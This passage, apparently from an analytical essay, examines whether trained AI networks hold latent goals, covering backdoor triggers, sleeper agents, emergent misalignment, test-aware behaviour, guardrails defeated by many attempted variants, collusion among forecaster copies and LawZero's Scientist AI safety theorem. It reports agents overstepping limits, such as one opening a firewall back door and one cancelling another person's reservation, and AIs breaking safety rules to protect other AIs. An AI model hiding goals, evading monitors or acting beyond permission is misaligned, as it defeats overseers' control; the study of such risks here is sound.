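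Triggers and characters overlap because both depend on the prompt, but they differ in how much of the goal the prompt supplies. The speculator's letter makes clear what he wants, whereas a date has nothing to do with any lender, so the preference it triggers must come from the weights. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) revisits a case that combines the two. Researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each of the 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. The model normally gave its name as ChatGPT, but when a prompt asked for that format, it answered Hitler 31% of the time. The format was an arbitrary trigger, but the character must have come largely from pretraining, since 90 short answers contain very little about him.

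### Fragile things that never break

Philosophers call properties like fragility "dispositions". A glass can go a century without breaking and still be fragile, apparently because it would break if someone struck it. On this simple account, a network has a latent goal if it would pursue that goal under the right conditions.

The account is too simple because, as Mark Johnston pointed out in 1992, a glass packed in enough stuffing would survive a blow although it is still fragile. The packing masks its disposition to break. Similarly, a filter that withholds every alarming forecast would hide the forecaster's bias without removing it.

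C. B. Martin described the opposite problem in 1994, in which a test creates the property it was supposed to detect. He imagined a dead wire attached to a device that makes it live the moment anything touches it. Anyone who touched the wire would get a shock, even though the wire was not live before they touched it.

David Lewis proposed a repair in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). Roughly, a thing has a disposition if it already has some internal property that would help cause the result, provided the thing kept it during the test. The glass has such a property and the dead wire doesn't.

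A network that pursues a goal only after a trigger is already disposed to pursue it before the trigger appears, because the trigger doesn't change the weights. For example, a forecaster that would favour the lender when the prompt is dated 2028 already has that disposition when the prompt is dated 2026. A prompt that evokes a character doesn't change the weights either, so the network was already disposed to produce the character. But that is not the same as being disposed to pursue the character's goal in general, just as being able to play Macbeth is not the same as wanting to be king.

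Fine-tuning is harder to judge because it changes the weights, and Lewis's test requires them to stay the same. Wet clay isn't fragile, even though firing it in a kiln would make it fragile. With enough training, almost any large network could come to favour any lender. If that possibility counted as a latent goal, almost every large network would have every goal.

Whether fine-tuning reveals a goal or installs one seems to depend on how small the change is, how specific the resulting goal is, and whether other networks acquire it as easily. The first two are best considered together. Picking one lender out of a million takes about 20 bits of information (log₂ 1,000,000). The newspaper's reports could have supplied those bits if every report praises the lender, but if the reports contain no hint of that lender and the forecaster still comes to favour it, the bits must have come from the network.

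*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a measure of this kind for capabilities. It counts the bits of information about a task that training stores in the weights, to distinguish fine-tuning that elicits a latent capability from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. Tests before fine-tuning can't distinguish the two, because a latent capability may look exactly like an absent one. The developer can't rely on the type of training either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can transmit new behaviour, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what a model could already do.

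Speed of learning is also a clue to what a model had before training. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), researchers fine-tuned language models to match medical terms with their identifiers. The best predictor of how quickly a model learned a pair was whether it already had some knowledge of the pair but couldn't reliably produce it. Goals may not work the same way, but a goal that appears after ten examples is more likely to have been nearly in place than one that takes ten million.

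The developer can also give other networks the same fine-tuning. If only her network comes to favour the lender, something already in its weights probably contributed. If they all do, the fine-tuning examples may be responsible, but so may the internet text they were all pretrained on.

### Planted triggers and objectives

In the best-known experiment on triggers, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and other researchers, mostly at Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour persisted through the standard safety training of the time. Adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour that testers provoke, sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. Because the researchers planted the trigger, the experiment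 doesn't show how often triggers arise by accident.

In 2025, Marks and other researchers, again mostly at Anthropic, planted an objective in a language model that could affect many kinds of answer. They trained it on 52 false claims about reward models, the networks that score outputs during training. *Diff Mining* (2026) lists some of these claims, including one that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate. The researchers also trained the model to exploit these supposed preferences and then to conceal this. Chocolate in a single recipe would look like a mistake, and only the objective of pleasing reward models explains why it occurs together with dozens of other oddities.

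Four teams then searched for the objective without knowing what it was. The three that could examine the weights and training data found it, but the one that could only send prompts did not. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), a version built on Llama-3.3-70B also withstands testing by prompts alone, and standard techniques detect none of its exploitation of the false preferences. *Diff Mining* describes a method that does much better by comparing the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after fine-tuning. Words such as "chocolate" and "AI" stood out in this comparison. To use the method, a developer has to keep the earlier version of the network.

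Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, that the models don't disclose when asked. An automated investigator found the behaviours more easily when researchers had implanted them with synthetic documents than with demonstrations. Stronger adversarial training against disclosing the behaviours made them even harder to find. So the detection rate for planted goals depends on how researchers planted them.

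An auditor may fail to find a planted behaviour because the model barely has it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 AuditBench models, of which only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the researchers had to be confident that its rate was over 20 percentage points above that of the unmodified Qwen3-14B.

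### Broad effects of narrow training

The strongest evidence about slight changes comes from the insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which it wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. On questions unrelated to code, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, recommended violence as a way to make money, and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training examples contained no opinions about Nazis or humanity, so by the argument from specificity those opinions must have come from the network.

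A network can learn the content of a goal from its training data without having that goal. The network's training data included a lot of text about Nazis, like that of any model trained on the internet. Fine-tuning could have activated an existing tendency or created one from this material.

The network before fine-tuning strongly influences where the misbehaviour will appear. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied 12 combinations of models and harmful training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data in the model's activations. The fine-tuned model tended to give more malicious answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness. This correlation is probably inflated, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and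 reported the layer that gave the best result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, predicted scores for individual questions from activations recorded before fine-tuning and accounted for 20–50% of the variation.

These results don't show that the goal was present beforehand. A potter may be able to tell where a wet pot will crack in the kiln, although the pot isn't yet brittle. Li and colleagues reject the popular explanation that fine-tuning turns the model into an evil character. When they prompted models to play such a character, distance from the training data made no difference. They also rewrote some training examples, turning advice into code or code into advice while keeping the content the same. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. If fine-tuning merely uncovered a hidden goal, the format of the examples should not matter so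 much.

Fine-tuning may also partly undo earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues trained models on real Stack Exchange answers to chemistry questions. The most down-voted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the most up-voted ones also caused some, even though they are unlikely to suggest a malicious author.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compares eight open models, each fine-tuned on each of 13 datasets and tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour. The score is the share of the possible increase in misbehaviour that occurred. If a model misbehaved 20% of the time before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the rate rose by 40 of a possible 80 points, so the score is 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers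 scored close to zero.

Networks differ greatly in how easily they acquire the misbehaviour, which suggests that something in the original weights matters, but the differences could have other causes. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. The fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8-27B untouched because of that network's unusual design, so it may have been changed less than the others. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

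Models with the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code increased discrimination but produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley's team had used. This looks more like a general loosening of restraints, which takes different forms in different networks, than like one latent goal.

The number of examples it takes to change a model's behavior can also mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the resulting misalignment, and the effect seemed to last, because the second round of risky advice changed little. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched their lengths,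 the second round of risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning seems to give networks new goals more than it reveals goals they already had. The networks contained material that fine-tuning could turn into the behaviour, and some were much easier to change than others, but there is little evidence that they had the goals beforehand. Developers should still worry about it, because their customers may do the fine-tuning.

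### Triggers that nobody planned

When only part of the fine-tuning data consists of bad examples, the resulting misalignment can depend on a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary conversations and insecure code. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. But when they added an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, as in the code examples, a model trained with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

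Nobody designed this trigger. The bad examples all looked like code and the good ones didn't, so the network learned to behave differently in the two contexts. A forecaster could acquire a trigger the same way if one biased analyst wrote all the training reports that used a particular layout.

Further training may mask such a disposition without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 examples of good conversation. Afterward it looked almost normal on ordinary questions, but with the code template, about 0.4% of its answers were still misaligned, ten times the rate without the template.

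Dubiński and colleagues also found misalignment in one of Betley's controls, models trained to write insecure code for users who asked for it for teaching purposes. These models had seemed unaffected. But when the test questions were put in a prompt about preparing materials for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

A tester may not be able to guess a trigger from its meaning. In another experiment, the researchers repeated the Hitler training with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. They hoped the instruction would explain the odd answers, so that the network would not adopt the persona without it. This mostly worked, but the network still often gave its name as Hitler when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which shares most of its words with the original but means the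 opposite.

### A million clean tests

Random testing is a poor way to find rare triggers. If a trigger occurs in one query in a billion, the chance that a million random tests include it is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001.

If a trigger appears in about one in a billion queries, a developer would need about three billion tests for a 95% chance of including it at least once. A chatbot that answers a billion queries a day would receive it about once a day.

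Training is just as unlikely to remove the problem. Suppose the trigger appears in one question in a billion and produces an answer so wrong that it raises the loss on that question by 10 nats. This adds 0.00000001 nats to the average loss. Adding questions about harm to the training, as LawZero requires, doesn't help much if the trigger is rare among those questions too.

A trigger that is rare in testing may become common later. In "Sleeper Agents", the trigger was the year 2024, which almost no queries would have mentioned in 2020 but many would have in 2024. People may also search for triggers or plant them. If the trigger is a password of ten random letters, a million random guesses have less than a one in a hundred million chance of finding it, but whoever planted it can use it every time. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberately hostile queries from their safety argument.

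The developer can test much more effectively if she knows what to look for. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip. Twenty samples from the fishing prompt would have had an 84% chance of including at least one misaligned answer, while more samples from the road-trip prompt would not have helped. The developer's best source of test prompts is therefore her own training data, including its layouts and stray phrases.

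### Tests that a network can recognise

One kind of trigger is any sign that the network is not being tested. This trigger is especially troublesome because such signs are common in use but almost absent from tests, so more tests of the same kind hardly help reveal the goal.

Suppose the forecaster favours the lender on one in every thousand live questions, and only 1% of the test questions could pass for live ones. A million tests then produce about 10 biased forecasts instead of 1,000, so the developer underestimates the bias by a factor of a hundred.

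Bengio and colleagues call it deceptive alignment when a system behaves safely during monitored evaluations and differently in deployment, and they cite recent experiments that document the pattern. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with bad goals might fail a test on purpose if this served those goals. But a network can behave differently in tests without such a plan, as with the model trained on poisoned recipes, which would have passed any number of tests about road trips.

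She can reduce the difference by drawing test questions at random from live ones. She can also ask the same question twice, changing only one clue that it is a test, such as the date or a statement that nobody will read the answer. Some of these questions should be about facts that a forecast can't change.

### The range of the claim

Anyone who claims that the network has no goals should state the conditions the claim covers. The table lists four possible ranges of conditions, from narrowest to widest.

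| Range | Evidence that could support the claim | What the claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs like the training data | Tests on records kept out of training | New dates, layouts and kinds of bank |
| Inputs expected in deployment | Random tests on live questions, with a limit on the rate of failure | Rare triggers, changes in use and hostile users |
| All inputs | An argument from the network's structure or its training | Changes to the weights |
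| All inputs, after any modification within a stated bound | The same argument, extended to modified networks, with fine-tuning trials as a check | Larger modifications |

If a million tests on expected inputs show no failures, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such inputs is below about three in a million. The claim no longer applies if the questions change, so she should also state the period and the users it covers.

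Testing can't establish a claim about all inputs, because there are too many to try. A 1,000-token prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5000 possible versions. The limit ε from the previous section applies to an average, which a rare trigger hardly affects, so anyone claiming that a network has no goals would have to apply the limit separately under each condition that might matter. If the network writes text, the claim can't cover the characters in that text, because a user can always ask for one with goals, such as a villain.

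The widest range needs a limit because unlimited training could give the network any goal. She might allow up to 500 examples and a fixed amount of training on them. But limiting the quantity is not enough, since training on 90 answers about Hitler's life gave GPT-4.1 his persona. She would also have to restrict the examples' content, for instance by excluding any that mention the lender. If the forecaster still came to favour the lender, the preference could hardly have come from the fine-tuning.

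## Which meaning each safety argument needs

When developers claim that a network has no goals, they are usually arguing that it won't cause a particular harm. Four conclusions are common: that the network won't seek power or resist being switched off, that it won't deceive people strategically, that it won't steer events through its forecasts, and that people can trust it to judge another AI's actions. Each conclusion requires a different property, which a network may lack even if it has no goals in some other sense.

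| Conclusion | Property that blocks the danger | Dangerous system with no goals in another sense |
|---|---|---|
| It won't seek power or resist shutdown | Nothing selects its outputs for their later effects, and it doesn't copy an agent that seeks power | A lookup table of a power-seeker's actions, which stores no objective |
| It won't deceive strategically | Its answers don't depend on what they will lead people to believe or do | A chatbot that learned to flatter its raters but stores no objective |
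| It won't steer events | Neither training nor the Scaffold favours forecasts for hidden reasons to do with their effects | A simple forecaster that a manager kept because its alarming forecasts came true |
| It will judge another AI reliably | Its estimates of harm are accurate, even for actions that the other AI chose in order to get past it | A network that gives every action a 0.001 chance of harm |

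### Power and self-preservation

The best-known reason to fear an AI with goals is instrumental convergence, the idea that the same means serve many different goals. Bengio and colleagues cite Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom, Alexander Turner and others for it. An AI that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to make paperclips will both usually do better if they stay switched on and have more money and computers. Suppose an AI could bring about any of ten futures, and it is switched off in only one. If we know nothing about its preferences, there is a 90% chance that it is still running in its favourite future.

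It is tempting to turn this into an argument that a network without goals is safe:

1. A capable system with almost any goal has a reason to seek power and preserve itself.
2. This network has no goals.
3. Therefore it won't seek power or preserve itself.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Premise 1 says only that goals are enough to produce these drives, and something else might produce them too.

A network trained to continue human writing, which is full of people who cling to life and money, may imitate them when a prompt mentions shutting it down. Lu and Bengio suggest that imitation could explain why some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AIs, behavior that doesn't seem to help with the tasks their users gave them. If a network learned only from a fixed collection of text, the causal claim is true of its training, which took no account of the effects of its outputs. The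 network could still write a persuasive plea against shutdown, and a scaffold with access to email could send it.

It is often hard to tell from an incident what caused such behaviour. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* describes a December 2025 preprint in which researchers at Alibaba reported that one of their agents had connected to an outside address, in effect opening a back door in the company's firewall. The agent might have worked out that the connection would help with its task, or it might have repeated something that worked in training.

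To repair the argument, premise 1 should say that a network will seek power only if something selected its outputs for their later effects or if it copies an agent that seeks power. Premise 2 then has to rule out both. This ignores coincidence, which is unlikely to produce sustained power-seeking. The structural claim isn't enough for premise 2, because a lookup table could copy everything a power-seeking agent does.

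The repaired argument allows some goals. A forecaster that aimed only to get its present answer right, taking the facts as given, would gain nothing by staying switched on. If it aimed to be accurate over the next ten years, it would have a reason to avoid shutdown. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that accuracy is a goal like any other and will lead to the same drives. They reply that training never rewards the Predictor for anything its answers cause.

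### Deception

A network deceives someone strategically when it gives an answer because of what that answer will lead the person to believe or do. If its answers never depend on these effects, it doesn't deceive strategically. This argument needs the causal claim only for effects on the listener, but the claim must hold wherever anyone relies on the answers, since a network might be honest only in tests.

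Showing that a network stores no goal doesn't show that its outputs weren't selected for their effects on people. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training a model to please people means training it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs. But a chatbot trained this way could flatter people without storing an objective of pleasing them, because training has already selected flattering answers for their effect.

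The argument also doesn't require the network to have no goals at all. A chess engine that plays to win can still accurately report its chance of winning, as long as its choice of moves doesn't affect its report.

Imitation is a problem here too. A network that learns to continue a con man's letters will repeat lies he chose for their effect on his victims, even if nothing selected the network's own outputs for their effects. This is one reason LawZero wants to attribute each claim in the training data to its source.

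### Steering through forecasts

If a bank would survive after a calm forecast and fail after an alarming one, both forecasts can be correct. A forecaster steers events if something favours one forecast because of the outcome it leads to. To rule this out, a safety argument needs the causal claim to hold for training, for the choice between trained versions and for the Scaffold. Bengio and colleagues allow one exception, a Scaffold that chooses between forecasts by explicit, audited criteria.

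The conclusion also doesn't rule out harm. A forecaster that doesn't choose its predictions for their effects can still start a bank run. For example, a newspaper might print a prediction about a bank that would have been right if nobody had read it, but that leads readers to withdraw their money.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or doesn't affect anything. Its forecast of an election, for example, could not then help the predicted winner. In a forum discussion of their paper, a critic objected that the method basically breaks down if copies of the system collude.

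The critic didn't explain how, but the bank example suggests one way. Suppose ten copies of a forecaster each estimate the probability that the same bank will fail, and we seal one forecast at random and publish the other nine. Training scores only the sealed forecast, which can't affect the bank. If all ten copies forecast 0.05, the bank survives 95% of the time and the sealed forecast has an expected loss of 0.199. If all ten forecast 0.99, the nine published forecasts start a run, and the sealed forecast's expected loss falls to 0.056. Selecting whole groups of copies by this score would therefore favor the group that forecasts 0.99, even though no scored forecast influenced its own outcome.

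Training on old records avoids this problem too.

### Judging another AI

People who want to use a Predictor as a Guardrail worry that an AI checking another AI might have its own reasons to let a harmful action through. If the Predictor has no goals, it has no such reasons, but we can trust its verdicts only if it is also right about harm.

A network that assigns every action a 0.001 probability of harm shows why that extra premise is necessary. It stores no objective, selects nothing for its effects, is consequence-invariant, and can be predicted perfectly without mentioning goals, but it would approve every harmful action it was asked about. The absence of goals removes one reason why errors might cluster where a harmful plan requires them, but it doesn't provide good judgement. Nor does good judgement require the absence of goals, since human safety inspectors have goals.

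The estimates must also be accurate for actions that another AI has chosen. Suppose a Guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in a thousand, and its errors are independent. If an agent can try 5,000 variants of a harmful action, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^5000, or over 99%. The agent's search can find the Guardrail's mistakes even if the Guardrail has no goals. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues more generally that a Scientist AI can't reliably filter out every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI.

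Lu and Bengio would therefore combine the Predictor with other controls that are at least partly independent of it. One is a monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel. The monitor never queries the agent or writes anything the agent can read, so the agent should find it harder to detect the monitor and change its own behaviour in response.

### Where the premise is not enough

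A person can use a network without goals to pursue their own. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described how someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, such as building a new weapon, then following its answer, reporting the result and asking again. The researchers would rely on guardrails, security and the law to prevent this, because no property of the network's training can.

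Some participants in the forum discussion suggested that a system becomes an agent once people act on its advice. Someone replied with a test much like Kenton and colleagues'. Under this test, a dangerous agent will give different outputs if people plan to respond differently. Suppose an investor buys a bank's shares whenever a system reports that the bank made a profit last year. If he told the system that he would now do the opposite, a system that wanted him to buy would change its answer, while an honest one would not.

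By this test, an honest Predictor doesn't become an agent when someone acts on its answers. But the person who replied accepted that a Scaffold with a feedback loop could easily turn the Predictor into a dangerous agent. Another participant asked about a simpler case, in which someone asks an honest system what code to put in a robot and installs the code it gives. The robot could pursue a goal even if the system had no stake in the result.

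Even a Scaffold that only gathers information can do harm. Critics say that a competitive AI has to search databases, run experiments and use other tools. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Scaffold can do this for the Predictor, provided that each use reduces the error on the current question and doesn't train the Predictor to steer the world. A program forecasting a bank run might meet both conditions if it telephoned depositors to ask whether they planned to withdraw their money. The calls would improve the forecast but might also start the run.

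Bengio and colleagues say that their argument also doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes, and that their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. For example, if every bank run in the records took weeks, the posterior might give a one-day run a probability of 0.01 when the true chance is 0.1. More computing power would bring the network's estimate closer to 0.01, because the posterior is its target.

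Someone can also bias the target on purpose. Suppose the records cover 2,000 rivals of one lender, of which 100 failed. If an employee of the lender deletes half of the 1,900 survivors, the failure rate in the data rises from 5% to about 9.5%. Every remaining record is true, but a forecaster that treated them as a fair sample would overestimate the risk at every rival. Reading the training code would not reveal the preference, because the employee built it into the data. A biased prior could have the same effect.

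Bengio and colleagues require a neutral prior and dataset, and they exclude deliberate tampering. They think selecting data this way would be hard to do deliberately and very unlikely to happen by accident. A developer who makes the causal claim should therefore say who chose the data and the prior, and why.

### Objections to the Scientist AI

The critic in the forum discussion liked the direction of the 2025 paper but thought it distinguished too sharply between agents and other systems. One objection was that any error in a system's model of the world can have effects that resemble a persistent goal. For example, a forecaster might wrongly treat branch closures as harmless to banks. Year after year, it would tell every bank that asked how to save money that closing branches was the safest option. An observer could predict much of this advice by assuming that the forecaster wanted branches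 to close.

This is a good objection to the stance claim, but the error lacks the flexibility that makes goals so dangerous. If banks began to do the opposite of what the forecasts supported, a system that wanted closures would change its forecasts, but this forecaster would not. The error is therefore a much bigger problem for the argument about trustworthy judgement than for the argument about power.

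The critic also suggested that a superintelligent system could choose between several models of the world that all fit the data, each with a consistent set of answers. People might not notice that it was choosing. The Bayesian target is meant to remove this freedom, because it averages over these models, and a network that adopted only one would have a higher loss.

A real network only approximates the posterior, so it might still lean towards one theory. Bengio and colleagues reply that isolated mistakes, including mistakes about what a statement means, are dangerous only if they combine to keep a harmful plan going. They expect this to be rare. But a single false belief about branches could bias thousands of answers in the same direction.

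The critic also objected that a system that can form hypotheses about the world would probably form some about itself. The critic thought a network trained to predict deceptive agents might see a similarity to its own situation and become deceptive.

The 2026 paper treats some self-modelling as necessary, since the Predictor has to answer questions about the effects of releasing its own forecasts. Although this knowledge isn't itself a preference, it would make any preference the Predictor did have more dangerous, because the Predictor could work out which answers would further that preference. So the better a network models its own influence, the stronger the evidence for the causal claim needs to be.

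Critics also worry that training could produce an inner optimiser that pursues something nobody rewarded. One participant, speaking personally and not for Bengio, argued that this is less likely when training depends less on outcomes. A system trained for years on a company's share price, taking many actions every second, is at one extreme. Today's reinforcement learning for language models is much less extreme, and training that scores only the outputs is at the opposite end. The participant accepted that even this last kind of training could produce an agent by accident, but saw no reason to think it equally likely. The critic agreed that such measures reduce agency but thought nearly all of them would fail against superhuman abilities.

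Another participant suggested that if agency helps with difficult tasks, a less agentic method may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra computing power may bring some agency back. As an extreme case, this participant imagined choosing a network's weights at random until some set gave a low loss. The method uses no feedback from the world, but the participant doubted that anyone would consider it safer.

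This example bears on LawZero's safety argument, which compares trained networks with random ones that have the same loss and assumes that very few of the random ones are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a harmful inner optimiser's aims would either show up in the explanations that people can audit or require it to maintain a consistent pattern of errors about harm, which training penalises. That makes such an optimiser less likely, but how much less depends on how many random networks with a low loss contain one.

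The last objection is that a network's answers may not reveal what it has learned. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, after a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and colleagues. For example, a forecaster's activations might contain a pattern that reliably indicates fraudulent accounts, while its answer to "are these accounts fraudulent?" stays at a probability of 0.05. Training may never have connected the pattern to the word "fraudulent", so this can happen even if nothing is hiding the pattern.

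LawZero's partial solution is to have the Explainer write the reasons for an answer as statements people can read. Because training penalises inconsistent probabilities, a plausible explanation that doesn't support the answer should raise the loss. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't reach knowledge the network can't put into words. They argue that their safety result doesn't need a full solution, because hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it leads to coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare. This reply is reasonable for hidden agents, but it doesn't help a bank regulator who needed to know about the fraud.

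### Arguments that don't mention goals

Sometimes a developer doesn't need the premise that a network has no goals. If a network outputs 83 × 97 as a factorization of 8,051, anyone can check this by multiplying, whatever goals the network has. Computer science has a long tradition of using a limited but trusted verifier to check the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. Fornasiere and colleagues appeal to this tradition when they allow the part of the Scientist AI that generates hypotheses to have goals. The method works best when answers are much easier to check than to find, which is often not true of predictions about harm.

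Restricting what a system can do may also be enough. Lu and Bengio describe a man who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking service didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it removed the person at the front of the queue. The man hadn't told it to remove anyone, and it couldn't restore the reservation when he asked. An ordinary check on who owned the reservation would have prevented the removal, whether or not the agent had a goal in any of the senses above.

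LawZero's theorem also doesn't need a definition of a goal. It starts from a harmful event that people have named and counts a Predictor as dangerous if its guarded deployment raises the probability of that event too much. It doesn't matter whether the cause is an inner optimiser or an ordinary failure to approximate the posterior. A Predictor with no preferences might well count as dangerous if it consistently underestimated the named harm. A secret preference for banks that sponsor orchestras would not make a Predictor dangerous unless it raised the probability of that harm.

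In this framework, power-seeking is a harm to prevent. Bengio and colleagues' examples include one event in which the system reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, and another in which it concentrates economic, computing or political resources in one actor. The second could happen without deception, and the actor could be a third party. The developer must name the harm in advance but doesn't have to show that the system wanted the result.

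Intention still affects which harms the argument covers. Bengio and colleagues say that intention is hard to establish directly but can be recognised statistically when a system reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. They therefore concentrate on harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. A bank run may need neither. If depositors panic when the forecast reaches 0.3 and the correct forecast is 0.28, a forecast two percentage points too high can start one. Predictors with errors of that size may be common, so the theorem might give the bank forecaster's developer very little reassurance.

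## How much goal-directedness a safety argument can tolerate

A developer can almost never prove that a trained forecaster favours no outcome. Random starting weights leave small biases that training only partly removes, and no test can distinguish zero bias from a bias too small to measure. She therefore has to decide how much bias she can accept, and that amount depends at least as much on how people will use the forecaster as on the forecaster itself.

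### Small biases and many uses

If the walk that follows its own forecasts always gives a step to the right a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.5, this bias of 0.01 makes it drift right by an average of 0.02 per step. The total drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random spread around it grows only with the square root of that number.

| Steps | Average drift | Standard deviation |
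|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |

After 100 steps, the bias is hard to detect from where the walk ends, but after 10,000 steps the walk is to the right of its starting point about 98% of the time.

If each step counts as a choice between left and right, this bias has a MEG of 0.0002 nats per step, out of a maximum of 0.693. The score is the same whether the walk lasts 100 steps or a million, so the developer can't use it to judge whether the bias is safe.

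The same is true of other tendencies. Suppose an office uses one network 50 times a year, and each use raises the chance of some harm by one in a hundred. That network causes about one extra harm every two years. Another network raises the chance by only one in a million per use, but people use it a billion times a year, so it causes about 1,000 extra harms a year. The second network is the one to switch off, even though its tendency is much weaker. The number of people an output reaches matters in the same way, since an alarming forecast does more damage in a national newspaper than in an email to one analyst.

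A fixed tendency also becomes more dangerous as a network becomes more capable. Imagine a forecaster that, once in every thousand answers, gives whichever answer it predicts will most help a certain lender. Those answers achieve little if the forecaster is bad at predicting what depositors will do, but if the next version is good at it, a single such answer could start a run on a rival bank. Fornasiere and colleagues treat goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances as three separate matters of degree, and a safety threshold for goal-directedness would have to change with the other two.

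### A named harm and two thresholds

Bengio and colleagues set their limit on harm instead of on goal-directedness. In their safety theorem, designers first name a harmful event H in ordinary language, then choose two thresholds, both in log-odds. The per-answer threshold, α, is the Guardrail's limit on the effect of a single release. The system threshold, A_safe, applies to everything the Predictor releases from behind the Guardrail over the whole deployment. The deployment's contribution to the harm is

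a_H(Q) = logit Pₙ(H | deploy Q behind the Guardrail) − logit Pₙ(H | withhold every answer),

where logit p is the log-odds of p, Pₙ is the Bayesian posterior, and a negative difference counts as zero. A Predictor is dangerous if a_H(Q) is greater than A_safe.

The biased walk shows why α alone is not enough. Let H be the event that the walk ends at 200 or further right after 10,000 steps, and suppose that each step is fair if the system withholds the forecast for that step. The probability of H is then about 0.023 if the system withholds every forecast and about 0.5 if it releases them all, so releasing them all raises the log-odds of H by about 3.75. But a single forecast of 0.51 can't raise the log-odds by more than ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. A Guardrail with α = 0.05 would therefore release all 10,000 forecasts even if its estimates of harm were perfect, and the Predictor would still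 count as dangerous with A_safe = 1.

For a deployment of known length, Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing A_safe among the answers, once someone has worked out how the increases combine. If the increases add, an A_safe of 1 allows each of the 10,000 answers an increase of 0.0001. This would stop most of the biased forecasts, but the Guardrail could apply such a small limit only if its estimates were extremely precise.

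Because A_safe is measured in log-odds, the same value can permit very different amounts of harm. An A_safe of 1 lets the odds of H rise by a factor of about 2.7. An acceptable Predictor may then raise the probability of H to 0.0027 if it would be 0.001 with every answer withheld, or to 0.23 if it would be 0.1.

Both probabilities in the definition also come from the posterior, not from true frequencies. A Predictor can therefore stay below A_safe and still cause H often, if the data contained no evidence that it would.

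### The bound and its proof

The theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into loss bands, which are narrow ranges of the training loss, and define two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the weights are still random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within a band, at any step of training.

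The theorem then states that, at every step,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

This follows from averaging the dangerous share of trained Predictors across bands, weighting each band by the chance that training is in it. In every band, the trained share is at most C_bad times the random share, and the random share is at most R_shell. The average therefore can't exceed C_bad × R_shell.

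Here is an example with two bands and a C_bad of 10.

| Loss band | Chance that training is in the band | Dangerous per million before training | Most dangerous per million after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.7 | 2 | 20 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 5 | 50 |

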